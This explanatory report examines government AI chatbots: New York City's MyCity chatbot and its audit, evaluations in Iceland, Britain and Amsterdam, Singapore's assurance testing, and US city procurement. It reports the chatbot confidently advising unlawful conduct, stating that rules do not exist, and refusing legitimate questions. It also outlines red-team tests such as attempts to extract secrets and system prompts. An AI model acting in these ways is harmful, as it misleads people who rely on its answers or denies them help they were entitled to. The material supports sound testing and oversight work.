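The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff each asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. When Rosalind Black, housing director at a legal aid group, then tried the chatbot, it answered that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that the city set no limits on rent. Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of restaurants and bars, had praised the new site in the city's launch announcement, but he later told The Markup that a business owner had already alerted him to errors.

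Nobody knows whether any owner acted on the bad answers.

### Warnings, then a shutdown

The city left the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Its page had carried a small note that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the story, the city called it a "beta product" and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*).

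Over the next two years, the city corrected some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. In March 2025, the city added content from 311, its general information service, to the chatbot's source material.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed cutting it as a possible saving. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it is unclear. The Markup reported in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) that it was offline by February 4. A spokesperson said that someone on the mayor's transition team had read the press coverage and suggested the cut. The city's monitoring seems to have played no part in the decision.

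### What the city checked

The city monitored the chatbot. In September 2024 its technology commissioner, Matthew Fraser, told the city council that his office collected data on the questions, the accuracy of the answers and the number of people served, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). His office later told auditors that it reviewed answers every week and deliberately tried to make the chatbot fail, a practice called red-teaming. In its reply to the audit, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) printed in full, the office put the chatbot's accuracy at 95–99%.

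When auditors working on the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* on the MyCity system (2025) asked for evidence of testing, they received a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary did not show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The auditors also disputed the city's two main figures.

| | City's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% every week | 84.8–92.7% in August 2025 |
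| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71.4% in July and August 2025 |

Both feedback figures appear to come from the same 50 negative ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those two months but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. Dividing 50 by 70 gives the auditors' figure, while dividing it by the total number of questions gives roughly the city's, which counts every unrated answer as satisfactory. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because people probably rate answers more often when they are annoyed, and an owner wrongly told that he could keep his staff's tips might well have rated the answer positively.

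The accuracy figures differ for a similar reason. The city calculated accuracy as a share of the questions recorded in its review, while the auditors used the larger number of questions people had asked. The auditors' method may understate accuracy because it in effect counts every unrecorded question as a failure. But the city also left out answers that its reviewers had marked as having "Room for Improvement", which inflates its figure. Even at 95% accuracy, about 110 of 2,200 questions would have received an inaccurate answer, and an overall percentage does not show whether those questions were about parking or evictions.

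By 2025 the auditors were mostly finding a different fault, in which the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. When asked where a restaurant could put its trash, it first said it only knew about city government topics, then gave a detailed answer when asked again. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered when the auditors put the words in a more usual order. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. In one weekly report, the city's own reviewers had listed 23 questions about government services that the chatbot failed to answer. Refusing is safer than giving false legal advice, but these refusals most affected people who write imperfect English. The city's August report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had found some by asking the same question twice.

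The city appears never to have published its test questions, the answers it marked correct, or accuracy by topic. It promised on its web page to delete most conversations within 30 days. That protects privacy, but an owner who later faced a fine would have needed a screenshot to show what the chatbot had said.

### How a chatbot with official sources gives unlawful advice

The city described a system that draws on its own pages, which suggests that it uses retrieval. Such systems commonly convert each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage that is close in meaning may still be legally irrelevant. For instance, a landlord might ask about "tenants on rental assistance" when the rule is on a page about discrimination by "lawful source of income". A page that explains how tenants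 apply for assistance could easily rank higher, and the model would then be working from an accurate, official passage that does not answer the question.

Sometimes the collection lacks the rule. Quartz pointed out that the city's website had the correct rule on vouchers, but the site has far more pages than the 2,000 or so written for businesses, and the rule may have been on one of the others. The ban on hiding funeral prices is federal, so the city's pages might not mention it. When Entrepreneur asked whether shops must post the full price including any credit card surcharge, the chatbot said no. A law requiring this had taken effect in February 2024, which suggests that the relevant page was out of date or missing.

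A model can also go beyond the passages it receives. In its answer about cash, the chatbot stated, "There are no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash". Official pages seldom list rules that do not exist, so the model probably did not find this sentence on one. It may have received passages about payments that left out the 2020 law and treated the omission as proof that there was no such law. It may also have relied on its training. In many American cities, landlords may refuse vouchers and restaurants may refuse cash, so a model that answers from general knowledge will tend to get New York's rules wrong.

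Nobody outside the city can match each wrong answer to its cause without the logs. But a deployer can guard against many of these errors by requiring the chatbot to have a supporting passage before it says that no rule exists, and by sending the user to a person when it has no such passage.

### What later systems do when the answer is missing

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested how a newer system behaves when its sources don't cover a question. Their study from Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, evaluated a government-funded service that answers questions about the European Union, before its relaunch for a referendum on accession talks. They used a model to write 287 questions from the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service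 and once by searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs then made 551 assessments of 449 answers.

| | Expert articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| At least one cited source flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, where it answered | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where it answered | 87% | 72% |

When the expert articles did not cover a question, the system usually did not guess. In 87% of the assessments where it failed to answer from the articles, its text stated that the material was insufficient. New York's chatbot probably faced the same kind of gap, but it answered that the rule did not exist. Newer models and the instructions each system received may each explain part of the difference.

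The model filled the gaps with weaker material from the web. Of the 110 web sources the reviewers flagged, they called 87 untrustworthy and the rest irrelevant, often because the page was an opinion piece or came from a partisan outlet. Flagged answers read about as well as the others, so a council officer who checks only the text would miss much of the problem. Giving the model a list of trusted sites had little effect, raising the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%.

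The comparison is less exact than it appears in the table. Reviewers could mark the expert articles only as outdated, and the web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the 6% and 35% measure different things. Reviewers could also see which method had produced each answer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so a city that keeps its pages current should see fewer gaps. It would still have to keep checking the answers, since about one in ten of those drawn from vetted articles failed on accuracy.

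Without such sources and instructions, models almost never decline to answer. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, an audit led by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that had no retrieval or web search. They collected 2,781 pages from the British government's website and had a model turn them into 22,066 questions with expected answers. They gave most of the models 7,355 of these questions and gave OpenAI's ChatGPT models 500. Ten of the 11 models declined fewer than 1% of the questions, and the other declined 1.4%.

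To score an answer, software split it into claims and a second model checked each claim against the expected answer. If the expected answer has 8 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of which are supported, precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and recall is 9/8, capped at 1. The score combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1), or about 0.86. Without sample answers to imitate, the models had median scores from 0.86 to 0.96 but averages of only 0.75 to 0.87. A typical answer was good, but a minority were bad enough to pull the average down, and a resident who gets a bad answer has no way of knowing it.

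The scores are probably too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 0.87, while making about 17 more claims per answer than the official text. To score that well, roughly three quarters of its claims must have matched an expected answer of around 500 characters. Either the model repeated itself, which the recall formula does not penalise, or the small model that judged the answers accepted matches too easily. Majithia and colleagues checked samples by hand and found good agreement, but people reviewed only 100 of the generated question-and-answer pairs. The near-absence of refusals is a more reliable result, and it means that a deployer has to design and test for refusal rather than expect it from the model.

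### Whether the city needed a public trial

Eric Adams, then the mayor, conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas", but argued that any new technology has to go into a real environment, according to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law defended by New York mayor*. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of the map service MapQuest. The defence has some merit, because real users phrase questions in ways a test team does not imagine, as the summer camp question shows, and a live service collects thousands of such questions.

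A tester who asked the voucher question once before launch would probably have caught the error, unless the chatbot changed afterwards. If ten people ask a chatbot the same question and all ten get a wrong answer, its error rate on that question is at least 74%, with 95% confidence, assuming the answers are independent. The city employs housing lawyers, labour inspectors and consumer protection staff, and one of each could have written a hundred such questions in an afternoon.

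Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to leave the chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Her criticism seems right for the weeks after March 2024, when the city knew that particular answers were unlawful. The city could have blocked questions on housing and wages the day it learned this and left the rest of the chatbot running.

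A trial also needs an end, but officials told the auditors in 2025, two years after launch, that they had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta. They had also announced no accuracy target for deciding its future. The city could have learned much of what it wanted by first giving the chatbot to 311 staff, who answer such questions for a living and can check doubtful replies before passing them on. Agencies in Amsterdam and Singapore tested models first, as the next section describes.

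### What a disclaimer achieves

The city relied heavily on its warnings. A spokesperson told Engadget that the site encouraged users to double-check answers through the links it gave (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024), but The Markup had found that the chatbot often gave none. An owner who has to search the city's pages to verify each answer loses the convenience the city advertised. Nobody appears to have measured how many users checked the answers.

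A warning may help the deployer more than the user by reducing the deployer's legal liability, but a Canadian case suggests that this benefit has limits too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, but linked to a page with the correct policy. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

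New York's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, alluded to the Air Canada incident at a panel in March 2024, shortly before The Markup's story, and said, "That can't happen to government."

The decision binds no court in New York, and it did not depend on a warning as prominent as the one the city later added. Courts are also generally reluctant to hold a government to mistaken advice from its staff. A business owner might therefore have less protection than an airline passenger. If he kept his workers' tips because of the chatbot's mistaken advice, the workers could still claim the money from him, and he might recover nothing from the city.

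Disclaimers can still be useful when they are specific. If an answer about tips comes with a note that both state and city law apply, and the phone number of someone who knows those laws, the owner knows what to do next. A general notice that the product is in beta leaves owners to guess which answers are wrong.

### The rule the city has proposed for businesses

In October 2026, eight months after closing its own chatbot, New York proposed a rule for automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would cover any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based, when technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. The company would have to disclose that it uses an automated system and let customers talk to a person instead.

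The system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without sending people back to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or incorrect information. Gold (2026) notes in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* that a business would have to connect customers to a person quickly when the chatbot can't do what they ask. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The city scheduled a hearing for November 19 and promised companies a transition period once the rule takes effect.

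The proposal is based on the city's consumer protection law and is aimed at companies, so it probably would not have applied to the MyCity chatbot. If it had, the chatbot would have had difficulty meeting the ban on incorrect information.

For a small firm, disclosure is easy, since it takes one sentence at the start of a chat. Accuracy is harder, because a firm that buys its chatbot from a vendor would be liable for answers that often only the vendor can correct. The duty to let users reach a person could be the greatest burden. A five-person shop may have installed a chatbot because nobody is free to answer the phone, and the burden would depend on whether a call back the next morning counts as timely.

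## Shared testing in Amsterdam and Singapore

New York could have asked its own housing lawyers and labour inspectors to test its chatbot. A small council has few such specialists and no time to compare 30 models, but it can use work that others have done. The City of Amsterdam tested more than 30 models in Dutch and published the scores. Singapore's government paired organisations that had built AI products with companies that test such products, then turned the lessons into free guides and tools.

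### How Amsterdam chose what to measure

Amsterdam calls its project "Grip on LLMs" (large language models, the foundation models that produce text). In the programme of PyData Amsterdam (2025), a conference for programmers, the city described the choice of model as one of the most critical decisions in designing an LLM system. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the city began by asking its own people what mattered.

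It set up an advisory board of nine staff, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025 the researchers asked them an open question about their values, then had them rate ten values from 1 to 5. Of the seven who replied, six gave inclusion the top score and five gave factuality the top score. Cost averaged 3.7. Knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data scored lowest.

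Board members then said in discussion that they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as its output makes its limits clear, so the researchers added honesty to the list as a separate measure.

The researchers put similar questions to users of the city's internal chatbot (presumably the assistant that Algorithm Register's *ChatAmsterdam* lists as in use since November 2024), and 429 responded. The users put quality and factuality far ahead of everything else and cared much less than the board about sustainability and inclusion. Samson and colleagues suggest that people focused on finishing a task may not know about the wider risks, but they did not investigate this. The board's make-up could also explain the gap, since two of its nine members worked professionally on diversity and sustainability. Users could also care more about factuality because they have to catch the chatbot's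 mistakes.

The city mostly followed the board and used the survey to check that it had missed nothing crucial. It chose six measures, ranking energy use and social bias joint first and factuality third. Another council could reasonably rank them in a different order, and would then interpret the same results differently.

### How the tests worked

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Factuality | 300 multiple-choice questions from three English tests, which GPT-4o translated into Dutch |
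| Honesty | 530 Dutch prompts that a model cannot or should not simply answer |
| Social bias | Ambiguous questions that invite stereotypes about age or disability, and simulated hiring decisions for gender and country of origin |
| Energy | Electricity per 1,000 prompts, for models the city ran itself |
| Cost | Price per 1,000 prompts |
| Training data | Whether the supplier published its data, described it or did neither |

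The city also tested two everyday jobs, summarising documents and rewriting official Dutch in simpler words.

The factuality questions cover general knowledge and reasoning, such as why volcanoes ring the Pacific. None covers Dutch benefits or Amsterdam's parking rules. The questions come from much larger tests, and a statistical method uses each question's difficulty to estimate a model's score on the full test.

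No Dutch test of honesty existed, so the researchers had several models draft prompts, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one prompt, they asked who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although the country has never had one. The Swiss model Apertus 70B answered with Dries van Agt, a man, and corrected itself only later in the same answer, which counted as a failure. The researchers compared possible judges with human ratings, then had three models judge the answers together.

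For hiring, the bias score is the largest gap between groups in how often the model favours a candidate, averaged over two styles of prompt. The average can hide a large gap that a personnel department would want to see. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a gender gap of 23 percentage points with one style and none with the other, so its score in the main table is 0.12.

Cost and energy are almost the same measurement for the models that the city ran itself, because both depend on how long the processor runs. Nearly all of these models cost roughly $12 per kilowatt-hour. So Samson and colleagues' findings that better models cost more and use more energy are really a single finding. The city cannot measure energy for commercial models because the suppliers disclose too little, which leaves a gap in one of its two top priorities.

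### Accurate models that rarely admit ignorance

No model came first on everything. These are seven of the 31:

| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | $0.87 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 | $0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 | $1.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.72 | 0.30 | $0.63 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 | $0.46 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.41 | $0.15 |
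| Apertus 70B | 0.56 | 0.42 | $0.68 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of the honesty prompts. GPT-4o, an older model, did so on 43%, the best result. Mistral Small 24B was nearly as accurate and as honest as GPT-4o at a tenth of the cost, had low bias scores, and has weights that anyone can download. Bias had no clear relationship with cost, so a council that buys a more expensive model still needs to test it for bias.

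Samson and colleagues suspect that newer training methods reward confident answers, and they warn of a possible trade-off between accuracy and honesty in the most capable models. The evidence for this trade-off is thin because it rests on GPT-5 and two Mistral models. Across all 31 models, the more accurate ones were slightly more honest. The paper also reports GPT-5's honesty score as the lowest, but the detailed results include four lower scores, all from smaller models.

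The honesty score averages five quite different things. The percentages below are the share of prompts on which each model acknowledged the problem.

| Problem with the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs newer information than the model has | 61% | 10% | 15% | 66% |
| Contains a false premise | 70% | 32% | 28% | 62% |
| Leaves out necessary details | 30% | 28% | 60% | 56% |
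| Needs narrow expertise | 4% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Asks for something other than text | 51% | 1% | 3% | 20% |

A resident who asks whether she qualifies for tax help without giving her income has left out a necessary detail. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are equally poor at detecting this kind of omission, and GPT-5 Mini is the best of all 31 models. A council that relies on the average score could therefore choose badly. No model scored above 12% in the row on narrow expertise, which is also odd. A capable model may be able to answer some of those questions, in which case it has no limitation to report.

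The test conditions probably made some models look worse than they would in a finished product. The city switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or reduced it as far as possible, and added no system prompt. A deployer can instruct a model to admit when it lacks an answer, and in the Icelandic study of questions about the EU, Gemini models usually admitted this when the expert articles didn't have enough information. GPT-5's low honesty score is a good reason to test whether it does the same before launch, but it doesn't rule the model out.

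At least one other result needs checking. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored about half as high as most models at summarising one set of news articles, but as high as the rest on another. Missing or cut-off replies could explain this more easily than bad summaries could.

### Scores that staff could not use

The researchers also interviewed 18 people across the city, from data scientists to policymakers, about how they choose a model. Even technical staff found public leaderboards confusing. They did not recognize the names of the standard tests and could not relate a score such as 88% to the job they wanted done. Several admitted that, given raw numbers, they would be tempted to pick the top-scoring model, although a lower-scoring one might do the job equally well and suit the city better in other ways. Some teams wanted political guidance on sensitive projects because they did not see the choice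 as purely technical.

The city publishes a web page that rates models' factuality and honesty on a five-step coloured scale. Icons show bias separately for age, origin, disability and gender, and short bars mark cheap or efficient models. The page also lists each model's licence and whether its supplier published the training data. A manager can see that GPT-5 does well on one scale and badly on another, but the page does not combine the measures to name an overall winner.

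Coarse ratings also exaggerate small differences near the boundaries between steps. On the page, Mistral Small's factuality score of 0.70 appears as three steps out of five, and Mistral Large 3's 0.71 appears as four. Samson and colleagues write that a difference of one percentage point rarely matters to a government's decision, and 300 questions are too few to detect it.

They recommend using the page to draw up a shortlist, then testing the shortlisted models on the actual task. That is sensible because the page leaves out a lot. It has no results for retrieval from the city's own documents, although many government products depend on it and the board had asked about it. It has no safety tests, such as whether users can get a model to ignore its safeguards by prompting it in Dutch. The bias tests cover four characteristics, while Amsterdam recognises sixteen grounds for protection. The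 city tested only models it could use through its own cloud on acceptable privacy terms, which probably explains why the list has no Claude or Gemini models.

The table is also going out of date quickly. Microsoft and OpenAI are both phasing out GPT-4o, the most honest model in the table. Its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5, but Xu and Wu were already comparing upgrades up to GPT-5.6 Sol this year. Mistral Small will stay available longer because the city can keep a copy of the weights.

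The tests should stay useful longer than the scores. At Amsterdam's prices, running the 830 factuality and honesty prompts through a new model would probably cost a few dollars, plus the fees for the judging models. The city has published its code and plans to release the honesty prompts, so another Dutch city could update the table on its own.

### Singapore's 17 products

Singapore began by testing finished products. In February 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the pilot. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Canada, France and the United States. They came from ten industries, including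 banking, healthcare and technology.

Most of the 17 participating organisations were not small. They included Standard Chartered, Changi Airport and a public hospital, though five were vendors developing products for other businesses. Twelve products served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. For 12 of the 17 products, a person checked the output as part of the work. Only three products used a model to run an agent. The rules required an outside firm to test the whole product, which had to be live or about to go live.

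Each organisation first decided which failures it feared most. The most common concern was wrong or incomplete answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content.

| Product | Main worry | Part of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or follow-up advice | Compared extracted facts with a medical expert's list |
| Airport chatbot | Unsafe content, needless refusals | Simulated many kinds of traveller and provoked the chatbot thousands of times |
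| Screening tool for job candidates | Unfair bias | Compared outcomes by sex and race |
| Malaysian customer service chatbot | Offence to religious or ethnic groups | Wrote provocations specific to Malaysia |
| Manufacturer's internal chatbot | Leaks of trade secrets | Tried to extract secrets and the system prompt |
| Anti-money-laundering assistant | Wrong names, dates or amounts | Inserted gaps and errors into 100 ordinary queries |

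Standard benchmarks were little use except for checking unsafe content. Ten of the 17 tests simulated unusual situations, nine used questions written for the product, and seven included deliberate attacks. People and judging models each helped mark the results in most cases. (The report gives 14 cases for one and 13 for the other, but its table and its text disagree about which is which.)

The hospital's test shows how a tester can trace a failure to its source. The product extracts facts from a patient's reports, then recommends a schedule of follow-up checks based on medical guidelines. The first test compared the final recommendation with an expert's. The tester, Softserve, then added two more tests. One compared the extracted facts with the expert's. The other ran those facts through the guidelines' decision tree, written as ordinary code, to see what the recommendation should have been.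 If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault is in the recommendation step. Many of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had scores but no such way to find the cause of a failure.

The example also shows why the expert has to help choose the measure. A standard score for summaries may weight every fact equally, but a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless even if it covers everything else well.

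### What the pilot cost and what it showed

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, a typical test would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The report gives no fees, and it says only that computing costs do not appear to have been significant.

Most testers ran a few hundred test cases because deciding what to test had taken up much of the time. That was too few to rule out rare failures. Two testers automated the work and ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

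Testers need roughly 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching at least one instance of a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. A guest essay in the report, by a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrongly puts the number at about 10,000, which gives a chance of 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A small firm that hires a specialist should still ask how many tests support a claim of safety.

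Finding suitable test questions was the most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases. Old records needed new labels, testers couldn't use some data because it was confidential, and invented questions had to resemble real ones. AI Verify Foundation also concluded that organisations underestimate how much time their own experts must spend on testing. A deployer's own staff have to decide whether answers about its service are correct, even if it hires someone else to write attack prompts.

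IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means the pilot cannot show how many products failed, what the organisations fixed, or whether outside testing caught anything their own staff had missed.

### The guides and tools that followed

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) explains that each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study, but brings no regulatory approval. By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 products in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group included an accounting app that uses agents and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. The organisers have to learn something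 new from each product, so a shop with an ordinary customer service chatbot might not get in if similar ones have already been tested.

That shop can still use the written guidance. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a free, voluntary guide that covers wrong answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. It advises a firm to set its pass mark before testing and to record its reasons if it changes the mark later. For some failures, such as illegal content, a product passes only if the test finds none. For others, a firm can compare the product with the person who used to do the job, a previous version or the underlying model.

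The guide also suggests that firms with little money run a well-chosen part of a large test, or run the full test once and repeat only the prompts that produced borderline answers. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, did not know where to begin testing. With help from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it listed how customers would use the product and found three main risks: wrong figures, leaks of company data, and somebody tricking the system into reporting zero emissions.

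A free toolkit called Moonshot runs many of the tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how a user connects the product, picks a test such as data disclosure and chooses the number of prompts. A second model judges the answers, and the toolkit gives a grade from A to E and a detailed, downloadable report. The instructions use GPT-4o as the judge, so users who follow them will soon need a replacement. They should check that the new model judges answers the same way.

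Singapore's government agencies get more help than private firms do. GovTech, the government's technology agency, runs a testing service called Litmus and a set of filters called Sentinel (GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?*), so an agency building a chatbot doesn't have to maintain its own. Agencies can also use approved commercial models with Sentinel's filters already in place (GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*).

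Litmus sends a chatbot 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers. The default pass mark is 95%, so a product could pass with 80 bad answers. The test is harsher than ordinary use, since most residents do not attack a chatbot. But IMDA says that even one failure in a high-stakes area, such as advice that misleads citizens, requires investigation, so an agency using Litmus has to read the failures as well as the score.

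In October 2026 IMDA added a guide for agents. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* outlines the guide's four-step method. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the tests cover which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what it decides. Those checks would have exposed the simulated Hong Kong agent's overly broad searches.

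### Which helps a small deployer more

Amsterdam's table is free and takes minutes to use. A Dutch town could use it to avoid paying ten times as much for a model that is barely more accurate, and would also learn to ask about honesty. But a town that buys a finished chatbot may not be able to choose the model, and a council working in English would need different results. The search can also give even the right model an outdated income limit.

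Singapore's guides take more work to follow and are more useful, because they deal with the product that residents will use. They are the better choice for a small deployer with someone who can spare a few weeks. Many small deployers have nobody who can, and for them a service like Litmus is more realistic than a guide of more than 100 pages. Most governments could run such a service for their local councils, and the councils would also no longer each have to write the same attack prompts.

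Small councils most lack a good set of questions about their own rules, and neither project yet shares one. Councils in one country apply many of the same national laws on housing, benefits and employment. If ten councils each wrote 50 questions with checked answers and shared them, each would have 500. Someone would have to update the answers when the law changed. In January 2026, IMDA was developing a similar test of Singapore law.

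### Whether outside testers have reason to be lenient

A deployer often chooses its own tester and may hire it again, so a tester that keeps finding serious faults could lose business to a more lenient one. The sandbox adds to this pressure because it lets testing firms meet potential customers, which the OECD lists as one of its benefits. A tester hoping for a contract will also be wary of embarrassing its partner in a published case study.

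Testers can also face pressure to be strict. A firm that wants to repair its product before launch gets little from a tester that finds nothing, and companies that specialise in breaking AI systems use successful attacks as advertising. Good testers are also scarce, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), and a tester with plenty of work can risk annoying a client. Leniency is more likely when the deployer mainly wants a document to show customers. Nobody has compared testers' findings for these two kinds of client, and the pilot's results are private, so they can't be used to check whether the findings differ.

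Singapore's remedy is to accredit testing firms. It announced the scheme in May 2026 because deployers had no clear way to tell which firms were competent, and AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists it among the measures that IMDA presented in October. The Edge Singapore reports that the scheme assesses technical competence, financial sustainability and operational readiness. Sound finances may help a firm resist pressure from one large client, but a skilled tester can still lack independence and choose easy questions. Fion Lee-Madan, a testing executive at Asenion, said that accreditation would also let firms prove their independence, according to AI Verify Foundation. That depends on whether the scheme examines who pays the tester and who sees the results.

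Common methods would make lenient testing easier to catch. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and deliberate attacks. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. A second firm could then repeat part of a test and see whether it got the same failure rate. The foundation could also assign testers itself and pay them from a common fund. New York's chatbot got its toughest public review from the comptroller's auditors, who did not work for the office that ran it.

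A small buyer can't arrange this kind of testing alone, but it can ask a vendor to disclose who chose and paid the tester, how many questions the tester asked, and which ones the product got wrong.

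## What U.S. cities learn from vendors before they buy

Questions about testing help a buyer only if someone asks them before the purchase and the vendor answers. U.S. city employees can acquire many AI tools without review. When vendors do fill in a disclosure form, they tend to explain what their product is for but not how well it works.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven U.S. cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves, so they depended entirely on what vendors sold or gave them.

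The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. The study defined AI broadly enough to include older software, such as gunshot detectors, so not every example involves a foundation model.

### How a full tender works

In a full tender, the city sets out what it needs and publishes a request for proposals. Vendors reply in detail, and city employees score the replies. In one city, ten evaluators each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. The city and the winner then agree on a contract, which the city council must approve in some cities. After that, the city starts using the product and is supposed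 to monitor the vendor.

When a city issues a tender, it can ask vendors about their products in the request, score their answers and write those answers into the contract. But cities designed these steps for every kind of purchase, from school buses to desktop computers. Their technical reviews usually covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers seldom asked whether the product gave correct results, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it works as its makers intended. One participant's team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk that it would give wrong answers.

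Cities often could not test a product until they had signed a contract to pay for it, because vendors kept their systems behind paywalls. When problems appeared, some employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### Purchases that skip the review

Much of the AI in these cities arrived without a full tender.

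| Route | How the city gets the AI | What it can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase below a cost threshold | An employee pays with a city purchasing card | The tender, contract negotiation and, in some cities, any notice to the IT department |
| Free tool or donation | An employee signs up online, or a company or university offers the tool | The same steps |
| Cooperative contract | The city joins a contract that another government has already signed | Its own tender and usually any change to the terms |
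| New feature in existing software | A vendor adds AI to a product the city already uses | The decision to buy AI at all |

Cost thresholds let a city focus on expensive purchases, but an AI tool's price is a poor guide to its risk. One city ran a $5 trial of generative AI. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool whose maker could use the recordings to improve its models, which might have exposed residents' information. An IT leader there said his department often learned of cheap purchases only afterwards. Some cities are stricter, and one sends even donated products through a central review.

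A cooperative or "piggyback" contract lets a small city buy without running its own tender, which it may not have the staff to do. But the city also inherits the first buyer's omissions. If the first city did not ask for access to a chatbot's logs, the cities that join its contract probably won't get it either.

AI features that vendors add to software cities already rely on are the hardest to catch, because cities get them without buying anything new. Several city employees struggled to switch these features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

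Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews that cities acquire most AI outside the formal purchasing process. They did not count purchases, so "most" is a judgement, though a plausible one because ChatGPT is free. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) reports that American municipalities generally have no mandatory register of the algorithms they use, so an outsider would have trouble checking the claim.

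### How some cities adapted

Three of the seven cities had changed their purchasing process for AI by the time of the interviews. Among cities that had acted or were planning to, the most common step was to add questions about AI to requests for proposals and new clauses to contracts. These additions don't cover tools that employees buy with a card.

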